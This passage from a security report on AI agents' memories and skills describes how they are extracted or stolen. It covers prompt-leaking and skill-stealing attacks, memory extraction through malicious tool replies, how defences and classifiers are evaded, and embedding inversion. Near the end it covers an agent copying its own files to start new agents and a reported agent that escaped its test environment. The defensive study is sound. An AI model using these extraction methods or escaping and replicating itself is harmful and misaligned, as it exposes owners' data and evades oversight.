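| Skills | Not covered | Covered if they contain new methods for building or running AI; otherwise unclear |
| Experience records | Not covered | Probably excluded as raw data, though methods for selecting and cleaning them are covered |
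| Adapters | Probably covered, as learned weights | The training method is covered; the adapter itself is excluded |
| Full snapshots of updated weights | Covered for frontier models | Excluded |

It is unclear whether skills count as insights because the definition of an insight is broad. Read literally, the definition could include any method that makes an AI system perform better, such as a skill that helps a laboratory agent. But all the detailed examples in the 2026 report concern how people build, train or run AI, whereas a laboratory procedure is knowledge about biology in a form an agent can use. The same doubt applies to a memory that records many software flaws.

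Suppose an agent works out a new method over a long session, and someone distils the log into a one-page skill. Because the definitions exclude raw data, an owner who followed them literally might put the skill in a protected compartment and leave the log in ordinary storage, even though the log contains everything in the skill and more. It would be safer to give a log at least as much protection as the most sensitive information someone could extract from it.

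A private adapter may still need protection when the model it was trained on is public, because the adapter could contain a restricted procedure. RAND's point that there is no value in securing copies of a model once its weights are public applies only to the public model. Adapters and text stores are also easier to steal unnoticed than a frontier model's weights, which RAND assumed take up terabytes, because they are smaller.

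Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen insight, such as a training method, is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights work immediately. A memory or skill is as easy to copy as a small insight, but it is closer to weights in how soon it can be used, since a thief needs only a model capable of following it. An owner who uses the insight levels for a sensitive skill should therefore not underestimate how soon a thief could use it.

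### Whether the law covers stores

Current AI law does not clearly require developers to protect their agents' stores. Goemans and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as rules that focus on how frontier developers build and release models. They note that the EU code also requires monitoring after release, which might reveal abilities that a model has gained from a store. They also cite US export controls on advanced chips, which limit the computing power an adversary can buy but don't protect a store kept as a text file.

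Whether SB 53 and the EU code cover a store depends largely on what counts as part of the model. Updated weights are the most likely to count, followed by adapters. A skill folder or memory that the harness loads is harder to cover with a rule about models, even if it adds more dangerous ability than an adapter does. Goemans and colleagues don't examine this question, so a developer would need legal advice on the wording of each rule.

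Other rules may apply because of what a store contains. A restricted laboratory protocol or classified information about software flaws could be subject to secrecy, biosafety or export rules whether it is on paper or in an agent's memory. An owner should check those rules before letting an agent take notes on such material.

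## How stores leak through the service itself

An agent can repeat a store's contents to a user who has no access to the files. A model has to read a memory or skill to use it, and anything it reads can end up in its output. Extraction means recovering a store's contents with only ordinary access to the service.

### Why a model can repeat what it reads

The harness puts a stored note into the same working text as the user's request, and nothing marks the note as text the model may use but not repeat. A developer can add an instruction to keep the note secret, but that instruction is also just text, and the model may follow the user's request instead.

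The attacker can also influence what the harness loads. Asking about a topic brings up memories on that topic, and a request that matches a skill's description makes the agent load the full skill.

Secrecy instructions often fail. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to extract the system prompts of 1,200 live applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model. On every platform, more than 80% of the applications leaked theirs. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure.

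Yang and colleagues studied three small open-weight models to find out why these attacks work. A model gives each token in its context a score ℓ and attention in proportion to e^ℓ, so a token that scores 1 higher gets about 2.7 times as much attention. In successful attacks, the attacker's request scored only slightly higher than the secrecy instruction but received far more attention, starting with the first token of the answer. This is a correlation, so the shift in attention may not be why the attacks work.

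### A memory shared by all users

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) demonstrated MEXTRA, an early attack on agents' memories. The attacker could only send requests, like any other user, and knew roughly what the agent was for. The attack targeted two GPT-4o agents, one that wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and one that shopped online. Each agent's memory held 200 past requests with the agent's solutions, and the harness retrieved the three or four most similar entries for each new request.

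With 30 prompts, the attack recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests (25%) from the health agent and 26 (13%) from the shopping agent. The harness retrieved 55 different requests for the health agent and 27 for the shopping agent, and the agents repeated almost all of them, so the main limit was how much of the memory the prompts could reach. An attacker who had worked out how the search ranked entries could reach more. With 50 prompts on varied topics, the shopping agent's harness retrieved 84 stored requests instead of 35, although the agent didn't repeat them all.

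When the health agent's memory grew from 50 to 500 entries, the number of entries recovered rose from 31 to 59, but the share recovered fell from 62% to 12%.

MEXTRA recovered users' requests but not the agent's solutions. According to the study, an attacker could easily reproduce the solutions by sending the same requests. The requests are the sensitive part for privacy, but the study didn't measure how often the methods in the solutions leaked, and those would be the main concern for proliferation.

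### What separating users prevents

Both of these agents kept every user's records in one memory. ChatGPT, Claude and the widely used memory system Mem0 instead tie each entry to one account and search only that account's entries. An attacker who tries MEXTRA on such a service gets back only their own records.

This separation doesn't control what a user's own agent sends to outside tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents SPORE, an attack that uses this route. The attacker runs an online tool that the victim's agent already calls, such as a weather service. The attacker can't see the memory, the model's weights or the agent's instructions, but controls the tool's replies.

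Those replies enter the agent's working text, where they can steer the memory search and get the agent to send the results back to the tool. The attack also leaves instructions in the session or long-term memory, so it can resume during later requests unrelated to the tool.

Gao and colleagues tested SPORE on agents they had built themselves, with a memory of 200 medical conversations. The table shows the results with GPT-5-mini.

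| Attacker's opportunities | Records recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 user requests that call the tool | 80.0 |
| 20 requests that call the tool, each followed by unrelated requests in the same session | 47.0 |
| One request that calls the tool, followed by 200 routine requests in new sessions | 76.5 |

Gao and colleagues describe the 80% result as extraction with unlimited opportunities, though they used 200 requests. The 76.5% result depends on the victim asking routine questions related to the text the attack left in memory. When the questions were less closely related, the share fell to 42.0%. When the memory held personal conversations instead of medical ones, 200 requests recovered 57.5%.

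SPORE recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records from agents on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents. The researchers set up these agents themselves, with Mem0 as the memory and test data instead of real users' records. They did not attack the built-in memories of ChatGPT or Claude.

Two defences reduced the 80% figure without stopping the attack. Telling the agent not to send private data lowered it to 32.5%, and having another model screen the tool's replies lowered it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, having the platform's software decide which records each tool may receive, since text can't make ordinary software ignore a rule.

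Separating users also does nothing for a store that every customer's agent is supposed to use, such as a company's own skill library.

### Asking an agent for its skills

In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (April 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a user could get an agent to reveal a skill. They installed ten skills in the OpenCode harness and ran it with five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7). An automated system wrote 120 prompts, ten for each of 12 strategies. Some strategies gave the request a plausible pretext, some changed its structure, and one was to ask directly. The researchers tried each prompt up to three times and scored the best response.

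Plain requests recovered the exact text of the skill in 48% of cases on average. The best strategy, which led the model through the request step by step, recovered it in 72%. Plain requests worked 90% of the time on GPT-5 and never on DeepSeek V3.2. But when GPT-5.4 estimated how much of the skill each response revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek's responses still averaged 0.69.

The main target was *find-skills*, the most popular skill in a public directory. Anyone could download the file, so there was little reason for the models to withhold it, and the text might have been in some models' training data. The researchers had also installed it themselves, without the protections that a company might add to a private skill. So the experiment shows that models will often repeat a file they have loaded, but not how often companies' private skills leak. Wang and colleagues also extracted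 the same skill through the ChatGPT and Claude websites, so the problem isn't confined to OpenCode.

*SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real owner's situation by testing skills that came with the services. It covered 40 skills on eight scientific research platforms, five open-source and three closed. An extraction counted as successful if it scored at least 0.7 out of 1. For the open-source platforms, the score combined shared wording, similar meaning and a model's judgement of how much had leaked. For the closed ones, the researchers mostly measured how consistently the service repeated its answer when asked again.

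A single direct request extracted 26 of the 40 skills, and up to 20 rounds of varied requests extracted 38. Every platform leaked at least one skill. On Biomni, a closed platform, a single request extracted none of the six skills. Repeated attempts extracted all six, after 5.7 rounds on average, so a test that stopped after the first refusal would have missed the leaks.

Some of these platforms made little effort to keep their skills secret. Anyone can read the code of the open-source ones, and Biomni and SciencePal, another closed platform, displayed complete skill files on screen while their agents worked. A service that took secrecy seriously might protect its skills better, but protecting the chat response is pointless if the interface displays the same text beside it.

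### Screening requests, adding instructions and filtering answers

Wang and colleagues tried defences that act before the agent sees a request, while it works, and after it has written an answer. The table shows how the last two kinds affected plain requests, averaged over the five models.

| Defence | Exact copies (%) | Estimated leakage (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 0.91 |
| A short secrecy instruction before the skill | 18 | 0.76 |
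| Secrecy instructions before and after the skill | 22 | 0.75 |
| SkillGuard-5, a detailed secrecy policy | 0 | 0.67 |
| A filter on the agent's answers | 0 | 0.05 |

SkillGuard-5 lists what the model must protect, tells it to ignore claims of special authority, and forbids summaries and translations as well as copies. It stopped every exact copy under all 12 strategies, but the models still revealed a large part of the skill.

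The filter compares each answer with the real skill and blocks it if too many words match or a model judges that it reveals too much of the content. It worked less well against the hardest strategy, where estimated leakage fell only from 0.81 to 0.39. The test also favored the filter, because it used the same model's leakage scores to decide what to block and to measure the remaining leakage. The low scores are therefore partly a result of the test's design.

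A model that screened each request caught all 120 attack prompts and blocked none of the 120 harmless ones.

### Why blocking exact copies isn't enough

A skill's value lies in its procedure, which remains intact when the text is translated or reworded. When Wang and colleagues asked for the skill in Chinese or in different words, exact copies almost disappeared, but estimated leakage stayed between 0.85 and 0.96. A thief can have another model translate the text back, and may want to reword it anyway, since that can make the skill more useful to a weaker agent.

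A test that counts only exact copies can miss a leak if the text has changed even trivially. Codex running GPT-5 never produced an exact copy because it garbled the encoding of some characters, but its answers to plain requests scored 0.99 for leakage. Kimi K2.5 with SkillGuard-5 in place also produced no exact copies, but its answers to plain requests scored 96% for words shared with the skill in the same order.

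### Why a perfect detection score can mislead

One automated system generated all 120 attack prompts from ten starting requests. The classifier's instructions described the kinds of pretext that system used, such as research or a safety audit. The test therefore shows that the classifier recognises attacks its designers anticipated. It doesn't show how well the classifier handles unanticipated requests, which a real attacker will look for.

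The sample is also too small to rule out occasional misses. If a classifier misses a share p of attack prompts, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts gets past it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Catching 120 out of 120 prompts is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 prompts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through. This assumes that the new prompts resemble those in the test, and the miss rate could be much higher if they don't. Yang and colleagues tested a leading detector designed for a related attack, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, and it caught only 38.3% of their extraction requests.

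In a more demanding test, Gui and colleagues gave OpenScience, one of the open-source platforms, a policy of checking each answer before sending it and replacing any disclosure with a fixed refusal. Three standard attacks then extracted none of its six skills, but the researchers' own attacking agent, SEEK, extracted one. SEEK records what each answer revealed and builds a library of attack skills. It collected partial descriptions of the target skill over several rounds, used them to ask more precise questions, and passed the success threshold in round 11.

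SEEK can also carry its notes into a new conversation, so a defence that checks each conversation separately may detect only harmless-looking questions. A service could track what it discloses across a customer's whole account, though an attacker might open several accounts.

### The cost to ordinary users

Stronger defences can make a service less useful. Yang and colleagues compared seven existing defences for system prompts, and the table shows their results on Llama 3.1 8B. A model scored both columns from 1 to 10.

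| Type of defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of normal answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or decoy text (four versions) | 5.6 to 7.1 | 7.1 to 7.6 |
| Detecting leaks in the output | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Replacing the text with learned numbers (two versions) | 1.1 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The strongest protection came from replacing the system prompt with a set of trained numbers, so that the model never reads the prompt's words, but the numbers didn't reproduce all of the prompt's effects. Yang and colleagues' method, AREA, keeps the prompt and trains a short series of numbers that draws the model's attention to the secrecy instruction. They report that it protects about as well as the two strongest defences, with answers more than 33% better on average. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and a defence could reduce answer quality by more or less on a current model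 with a long skill.

### Keeping the text away from the model

ClawBio, another of the open-source platforms, has a stricter mode in which the model never reads the skills, so it can't repeat them. The model sees a short description of each task and calls a fixed function, and ordinary software then runs the skill. All six of ClawBio's skills leaked in the normal mode, but the three standard attacks extracted none in the stricter mode. Gui and colleagues report that the agent could still do its normal work in the stricter mode.

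The stricter mode also tells the model not to disclose system files, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from hiding the text. Gui and colleagues don't report using SEEK against it. The approach suits skills whose steps a program can carry out, but it can't protect advice the model has to interpret, such as how to choose between two lines of attack on a network. Outsiders may also be able to rebuild a hidden skill from the steps they see an agent take, as *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) found.

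Memory is harder to hide because the agent usually has to read an entry to use it. The owner can still limit which entries the agent searches. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions about a security product doesn't need to search a collection of undisclosed software flaws.

### Running an extraction test

An owner can test a service before outsiders do:

1. Set up a copy of the service with the same model, harness, tools and defences. Fill its memory with made-up records, so that the test puts no real data at risk.
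2. Have the testers use it as ordinary customers would, starting with plain requests. They should also try to reach one account's memory from another, and to collect records through a tool they control.
3. Let them adapt. They should be able to learn from refusals, restart conversations and keep notes. Gui and colleagues allowed 20 rounds per skill, but a determined attacker could afford many more.
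4. Record everything a user or tool can see, including the inputs to tools and any files the interface displays.
5. Combine the fragments from all the conversations and compare them with the original.
6. Send a large number of normal requests as well, to find out how often the defences block legitimate work.

The owner should decide what counts as a failure before the test begins. The 0.7 threshold that Gui and colleagues used is reasonable for comparing platforms, but it is too lenient for a dangerous store, because a response could score far below it and still reveal the one setting that makes a restricted protocol work. The owner should therefore list the details that an adversary couldn't find elsewhere and count the recovery of any of them as a failure, regardless of the wording, the language or the number of conversations it took.

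The frozen-store test can catch leaks that such a list misses. The owner gives the recovered text to another model and measures whether that model gets better at the dangerous task. If it does, the store has failed the test, even if no single fragment looked important.

Results should show how many stores or entries leaked, because the percentage of failed attempts can be misleading. If a service refuses 99 requests for a skill but reveals it on the hundredth, the attacker has the skill even though 99% of the attempts failed.

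Testers without access to the original must also check that the model hasn't invented a plausible answer. When a developer couldn't confirm a leak, Yang and colleagues sent the same request ten times and looked for consistent content in at least seven answers. Two researchers then checked that content. An owner can compare an answer with the original text, so one match is enough.

A pass applies only to the version tested, so the owner should repeat the test after changing the model, harness or tools, and whenever the agent adds sensitive entries to the store. Even then, a pass shows only that these testers found no leak within their budget. If a single leak could cause severe harm, the owner should keep the store out of any service that outsiders can use.

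## How stores are copied from files and systems

A thief who can read a store's files bypasses the model's refusals and output filters. The files are often in more places than their owner realises, because ordinary software makes copies as it runs.

### Where the copies are

The earlier note about starting Redis is a file that Claude Code saved on the programmer's machine. When a later session loads the note, the harness sends it to the servers that run the model, and the session's log then contains it too. If the company backs up its laptops, the backup holds both the note and the log. Deleting the original note does not delete these copies.

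| Place | What is there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| User's machine | Notes, skill folders, session logs | The user, the company's administrators, and any program running under the user's account, including malware |
| Version control | Shared instruction files and skills | Everyone with access to the project, plus former members who kept a copy |
| Shared database | The memory of a team or service | The service's software, database administrators, and anyone with the password |
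| Logs | Whole sessions, including the memories and skills the agent loaded | Engineers who investigate faults, and any outside monitoring company |
| Backups | All of the above, including entries the owner has since deleted | Backup administrators, and the storage company unless only the owner holds the key |
| Search index | A list of numbers for each entry, often beside the text | The same people as for the database, and the search company if it hosts the index |
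| Training pipeline | Selected logs, corrections and expert answers | Researchers, and contractors who supply or mark the data |
| Outside memory provider | The whole memory | The provider's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems |
| Model provider | Whatever the harness loads for each request | The provider, and any company that relays the request |

Some of these places may hold passwords as well as lessons. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, Chris Latimer, who runs the agent-memory company Vectorize, raised the problem of access keys stored in plain text. He has a product to sell, but a thief who finds such a key can still use it to get into other systems.

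Copies that pass through model providers are easy to forget. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos sent two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained decoy secrets, such as passwords and cloud keys, that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have seen the prompt. According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), the test ran from July to November 2026 and found intruders inside at least three companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. Intermediaries also read prompts and passed them to other companies, even when a setting in the request forbade keeping data.

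OpenRouter, which relays requests to many providers, responded by dropping three providers and no longer listing 125 connections as keeping no data. The decoys were not agents' memories, but a harness sends memories and skills in the same prompts, so the intruders could have read those too.

### Size as a defence

A large file takes time to steal if the owner limits how much data can leave the network:

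Time to remove a file = size of the file / outbound limit

The table assumes that the limit stays at 1 GB a day, the thief can use all of it, the data isn't compressed, and a terabyte is 1,000 GB.

| File | Size | Time to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| Compressed weight difference for an 8-billion-weight model | 2.97 GB | 3 days |
| Text store | 50 MB | 72 minutes |
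| Rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B | 35 MB | 50 minutes |
| The part of Claude Code's memory index that loads at startup | 25 KB | 2 seconds |

A thief could copy the text store faster than these times. If the limit is a daily quota with no cap on speed, a thief could send out 50 MB in seconds, using only 5% of one day's allowance. Text also compresses well. Few thieves would need the whole store, since 50 MB holds about 2,500 skills at the recommended maximum length, assuming four characters per token.

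Tightening the limit doesn't help much. To make copying 50 MB take 1,000 days, the owner would have to limit outgoing data to 50 KB a day, or about 12,500 tokens. An agent whose model runs on another company's servers can send more than that in a single request.

Raw experience records can be far larger than notes, especially if they include screenshots, so a limit on outbound data may still slow down someone copying the whole collection. It would not protect a short skill distilled from those records.

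### Which protections for weights still work

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists measures for protecting the weights of a deployed model, including restricting access by role, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. All of these can also be applied to a text store, but some work less well there.

Access restrictions carry over best to agent stores because few people need to read a whole store, although every agent that uses one needs to read at least some of it. Encryption in transit stops someone on the network from reading the text, but the model provider has to decrypt it to run the model.

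Encrypting stored data protects it if a laptop is lost or a backup disk is stolen, but may do nothing against malware already running on the user's machine. Rubín points out in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that the malware can still get the data if the key is stored beside the database, or if the application unlocks everything for any program the user runs.

Keeping the store on secure servers would avoid that problem, but products like Claude Code save notes on each programmer's machine. An owner could use secure servers for only the few stores that need strong protection.

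Limits on outbound data and alarms for unusually large transfers don't protect text stores, because text is small. Text stores also lack the protection of needing expensive hardware, since a thief needs data-centre machines to run a leading model's weights but can read text on a phone. A full snapshot of updated weights keeps all of these protections, but a small adapter loses most of the protection that comes from size.

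### Recovering text from a search index

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A separate model φ turns a text x into an embedding e = φ(x), and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The vector indices described earlier are collections of embeddings.

Some organisations keep only the embeddings of sensitive text, on the assumption that nobody can turn them back into words. A method called vec2text often can:

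1. A model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings makes a first guess at the text behind a stolen embedding.
2. The thief puts the guess through the same embedding model that the owner used.
3. A second trained model compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the guess.
4. The thief repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

In the method's original 2023 tests, the strongest setting recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested it on newer embedding models, using 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how often the recovered text matched the original exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

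| Embedding model | Numbers in each embedding | General instructions (%) | Health instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 768 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 1,024 | 18.5 | 31.6 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 24.5 | 47.4 |

Many of the other guesses were close. Ordinary prose scored between 87 and 98 on a scale where 100 is identical meaning in context. Health instructions may have scored highest because many of them follow a pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease.

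Short pieces of code were the hardest to recover, with scores of 47 to 68 on the same scale. If a store holds dangerous material, a lesson in plain English may therefore be recovered nearly intact, while a working attack could be recovered as code that doesn't run. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly, and one wrong number can ruin a laboratory protocol.

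The tested texts were also much shorter than most skills. A longer text has to fit into a list of numbers of the same length, so it should be harder to recover exactly, although splitting a skill into short passages for search makes recovery easier. However, the researchers allowed only five rounds of correction and considered only one guess at a time, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

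The attack requires modest computing power. Training both models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five high-end graphics cards, and the thief can then reuse them on any index built with the same embedding model.

Owners can add random noise to the stored embeddings, a defence that *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) covers. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack in which the attacker trains a model to remove the noise and then recovers the text. Noise can also make the owner's searches less accurate, so it is a poor substitute for controlling who can copy the index.

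### When the thief doesn't know the embedding model

To use Vec2text, a thief needs access to the embedding model that the owner used. The model is often easy to identify, because a settings file may name it and the number of values in each embedding narrows the possibilities.

Even without this information, a thief can sometimes translate the embeddings into those of a familiar model. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator, vec2vec, on a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text embedded by both. It learned to produce embeddings that resembled the second model's, preserved the distances between texts, and returned to roughly their original values when translated back.

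The researchers tested the translation by checking whether each translated embedding was closer to its true counterpart than to any of about 8,000 others. Between text-only models, this was true 82% to 100% of the time on the kind of text used for training. On medical records, the figure ranged from 1% to 100% across pairs of models and was below 30% for just over half of them.

The researchers then tried to recover text from the translated embeddings. With the best pairs of models, GPT-4o rated the recovered text as revealing some information about 80% of emails and 67% of tweets. The test used only 50 emails, and "some information" is a weak standard. An email about an expense report awaiting approval produced a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement, which reveals the topic but little else.

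The method also needs many embeddings. For one pair of models, the correct match ranked first 92% of the time with a million embeddings from the unknown model and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000. A single agent's memory of a few hundred entries would be far too small, but a large service's shared index might be big enough. At four bytes per number, 50,000 of these embeddings take only about 154 MB.

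A thief who steals an index without its source text can still use it, mainly to find out what the store covers. If they know the embedding model, they can also search the index directly. For example, they could embed a description of a suspected software flaw and check the index for a very close match. A match might tell them which product to examine, even if they can't recover the attack itself.

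The owner of a sensitive store should protect the index as carefully as the text. Many systems keep the text and the embeddings in the same database anyway, because the harness has to give the model text to read.

### Documented thefts in 2026

The clearest confirmed theft of an agent's memory involved OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied a user's MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, along with soul.md, which sets out how the agent should behave. The malware also took a private key and an access token. The Hacker News (2026) reported the case in February.

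The malware copied files with certain extensions and folder names. It wasn't searching specifically for agents' memories, but the agent's folder matched. The harm Hudson Rock describes is loss of privacy and possible access to the user's accounts. Nothing suggests that the thief used the memory to improve another agent.

Since then, criminals have begun to target agents' files. Rubín, who works for the security company Gen, found malware with instructions to collect data from Claude, Codex, Cursor and other coding tools. That data can include conversation histories and traces of projects. Over three months, Gen detected two of these malware families among tens of thousands of its users, though a detection doesn't mean that the malware stole anything. Targeting another agent may take only one new folder path, which the operator can send to computers already infected.

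Most of these thieves probably want money. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes malware that takes login and settings files, which criminals can resell or use to run up charges on the victim's account. But someone who buys a stolen conversation history could use it for other purposes.

Security Point Break (2026) reported a malicious software package that tried to upload a folder where Claude handles users' files and its own outputs. The package had an estimated 676 downloads, and researchers saw about seven thefts in progress. The folder could have held anything from drafts to source code, so it isn't known whether the thief got any stored lessons or skills.

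#### The Claude Code leak

The largest confirmed copying involved a harness. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a 59.8 MB file that revealed Claude Code's source code, about 512,000 lines according to VentureBeat. Anthropic removed the file promptly, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. Someone also rewrote the code in another programming language. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) quotes the software writer Gergely Orosz, who argued that copyright takedown notices could remove the copies but not the rewrite.

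The harness leak is the most likely of these cases to have given outsiders some ability, although a harness isn't a store, because its code doesn't contain what an agent has learned in use. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 with skills scored 8 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Customers could already use Claude Code, so the leak would mainly benefit people who wanted to adapt the harness's methods for other models. No published test seems to have measured how much they gained.

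#### Possible theft of training data

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a software library for calling language models.

A criminal group claimed to have taken about 4 TB of data from Mercor, including 939 GB of source code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor hadn't confirmed that claim when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. By then, Meta had paused its work with the company, and OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. If the thieves did get expert answers or records of agents' work, they could use them to train a more capable model, but the confirmed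 facts don't establish that the breach led to such a gain.

#### Exposure without known copying

Researchers sometimes find a publicly accessible store before anyone is known to have copied it. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (October 2026) reported that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files open, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody had confirmed any malicious access. The exposure was a serious privacy failure because the logs contained personal information, but it isn't evidence that anyone gained an ability from the files.

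These cases show that thieves do copy agents' files, but none includes evidence that someone used a stolen store to carry out a dangerous task they couldn't do before. A successful thief would have little reason to reveal such use, and an owner who investigates a breach will usually look for misused passwords rather than a rival agent that has suddenly improved.

### Agents that copy their own files

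An agent could also copy its own files. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a scenario, proposed by the writer Egg Syntax, in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and behaviour, then starts new agents with those files in their context. The agent needs access to a model and somewhere to run a harness, but it doesn't have to steal any weights.

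The essay generally favours learning through text because people can read and check it, but acknowledges that this scenario is an exception, since an agent whose lessons are all in files can easily take them along. The new agents might still behave differently if they run on another model, as the earlier transfer tests showed.

The full sequence has only been proposed, but people have observed parts of it. The essay describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to copy and share prompts that would recreate the personas elsewhere. In July 2026, according to HiddenLayer, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment left its own tools and working material in two public repositories. The agent was apparently trying to get the answer to its test, and there is no evidence that it used the files to start another copy of itself.

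## Keeping stores secure across many deployments

A company that runs an agent for thousands of customers has to decide whether to keep what the agents learn in one shared store or in separate ones. Agents that pool their lessons improve faster, but a thief who breaks into the shared store once may get everything. Separate stores limit the damage from one theft but leave the company with more stores to protect.

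### Four ways to arrange the stores

A tenant is one customer or organisation whose data a shared service keeps apart from everyone else's. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What agents can learn from one another | What one breach exposes | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared store | Everything any agent has saved | The whole store | The operator |
| One store per tenant | Lessons from the same organisation only | One tenant's lessons, unless the intruder gets into something all tenants share | The tenant for its own users, the operator for everyone |
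| A central service that returns only relevant items | Lessons from all tenants, a few at a time | Through a customer's account, whatever that account can retrieve; through the service itself, everything | The operator, for future requests |
| Full copies on customers' machines | Everything up to the last update, but new lessons only if customers send them back | The whole store, from any one copy | Nobody, once a customer can read the copy without the operator's help |

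Pooling lessons across users helps, though not by much in the tests so far. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, compared agents given only their own user's past lessons with agents also given lessons from other users. On a test of using real websites, the shared lessons raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points across four models. That test favoured sharing, because the user's own history contained nothing from the website being tested. On a test of personal services such as travel booking, the average gain was about 1.8 points.

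Pooling memories may matter more for learning speed. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their memories reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed about 500 questions to do as well.

If a store could spread a dangerous ability, keeping tenants apart seems worth losing a few points. If tenants need to share, a central service is usually safer than giving each one a full copy, because the operator can cut off an account. A patient customer could still copy the store a few items at a time, so the operator should limit how many different items each account can retrieve.

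### The risk from a thousand copies

When customers' machines hold full copies of a store, a thief can try all of them and needs to steal only one. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over five years it rises to 99.3%. To lower the yearly chance to 1%, the owner would have to make each copy about a hundred times less likely to be stolen, on machines that other people control.

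A central store can be the better choice even if it attracts far more attacks. With a 5% yearly chance of a breach, it would still be less than a tenth as likely to have its contents stolen as the 1,000 copies.

A thousand separate tenant stores, each with the same 0.1% risk of theft, also have a 63% chance of at least one theft, but each theft exposes only one tenant's lessons. If only one tenant's store holds the dangerous material, the chance that it is stolen is 0.1%. This advantage disappears if all the agents have learned the same dangerous method, because then stealing any one store is enough to get it.

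#### When one flaw opens every store

The calculation assumes independent thefts, which is unrealistic when every deployment runs the same harness, memory software and login system. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance that an attacker finds a flaw that opens all 1,000 at once. The chance of at least one theft rises only from 63.2% to 63.6%, but the chance of losing all 1,000 rises from practically zero to 1%. This makes little difference for identical copies, since one theft already exposes everything, but it undoes the benefit of keeping tenant stores separate.

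Tenants often share storage as well as software. Gao and colleagues note that Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them with filters on each query. A faulty filter could expose many users' memories, and an intruder with direct access to the database could bypass the filters. Separate databases with separate passwords cost more to run, but they don't rely on the software filtering every query correctly.

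Some leaks don't require a bug. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how software that serves one model to many tenants may save its computations and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. This reuse can reveal one tenant's prompt to another.

An operator can make deployments less likely to fail together by using separate keys for each tenant, releasing software updates to a few deployments first, and keeping the most sensitive stores on a separate system.

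### Saving less and labelling what remains

An agent that saves fewer lessons leaves fewer for an attacker to steal, and being selective can also improve its work. In *Learning to Share* (2026), teams of agents working in parallel used a filter to decide which steps to save in a shared memory. On the GAIA research questions, the filtered memory raised accuracy over no shared memory by 5.6 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.2 points for GPT-5.1. Filtering with a full language model was more accurate than saving everything, but it took extra computation.

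That filter selected steps for usefulness, and the most dangerous entries may also be the most useful. An owner would need separate rules about danger, such as never saving a working attack to a shared store. Hu and colleagues' system instructs a model to replace user-specific details with general descriptions before it shares a lesson. The model can fail to do this, so someone should check a sample of what it shares.

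Each saved entry needs a label that records who wrote it, what it came from and who may read it. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that if software gives a whole session the label of its most sensitive item, most of the memory becomes unusable. Its design labels each entry separately, keeps entries private by default and never automatically shares highly sensitive ones.

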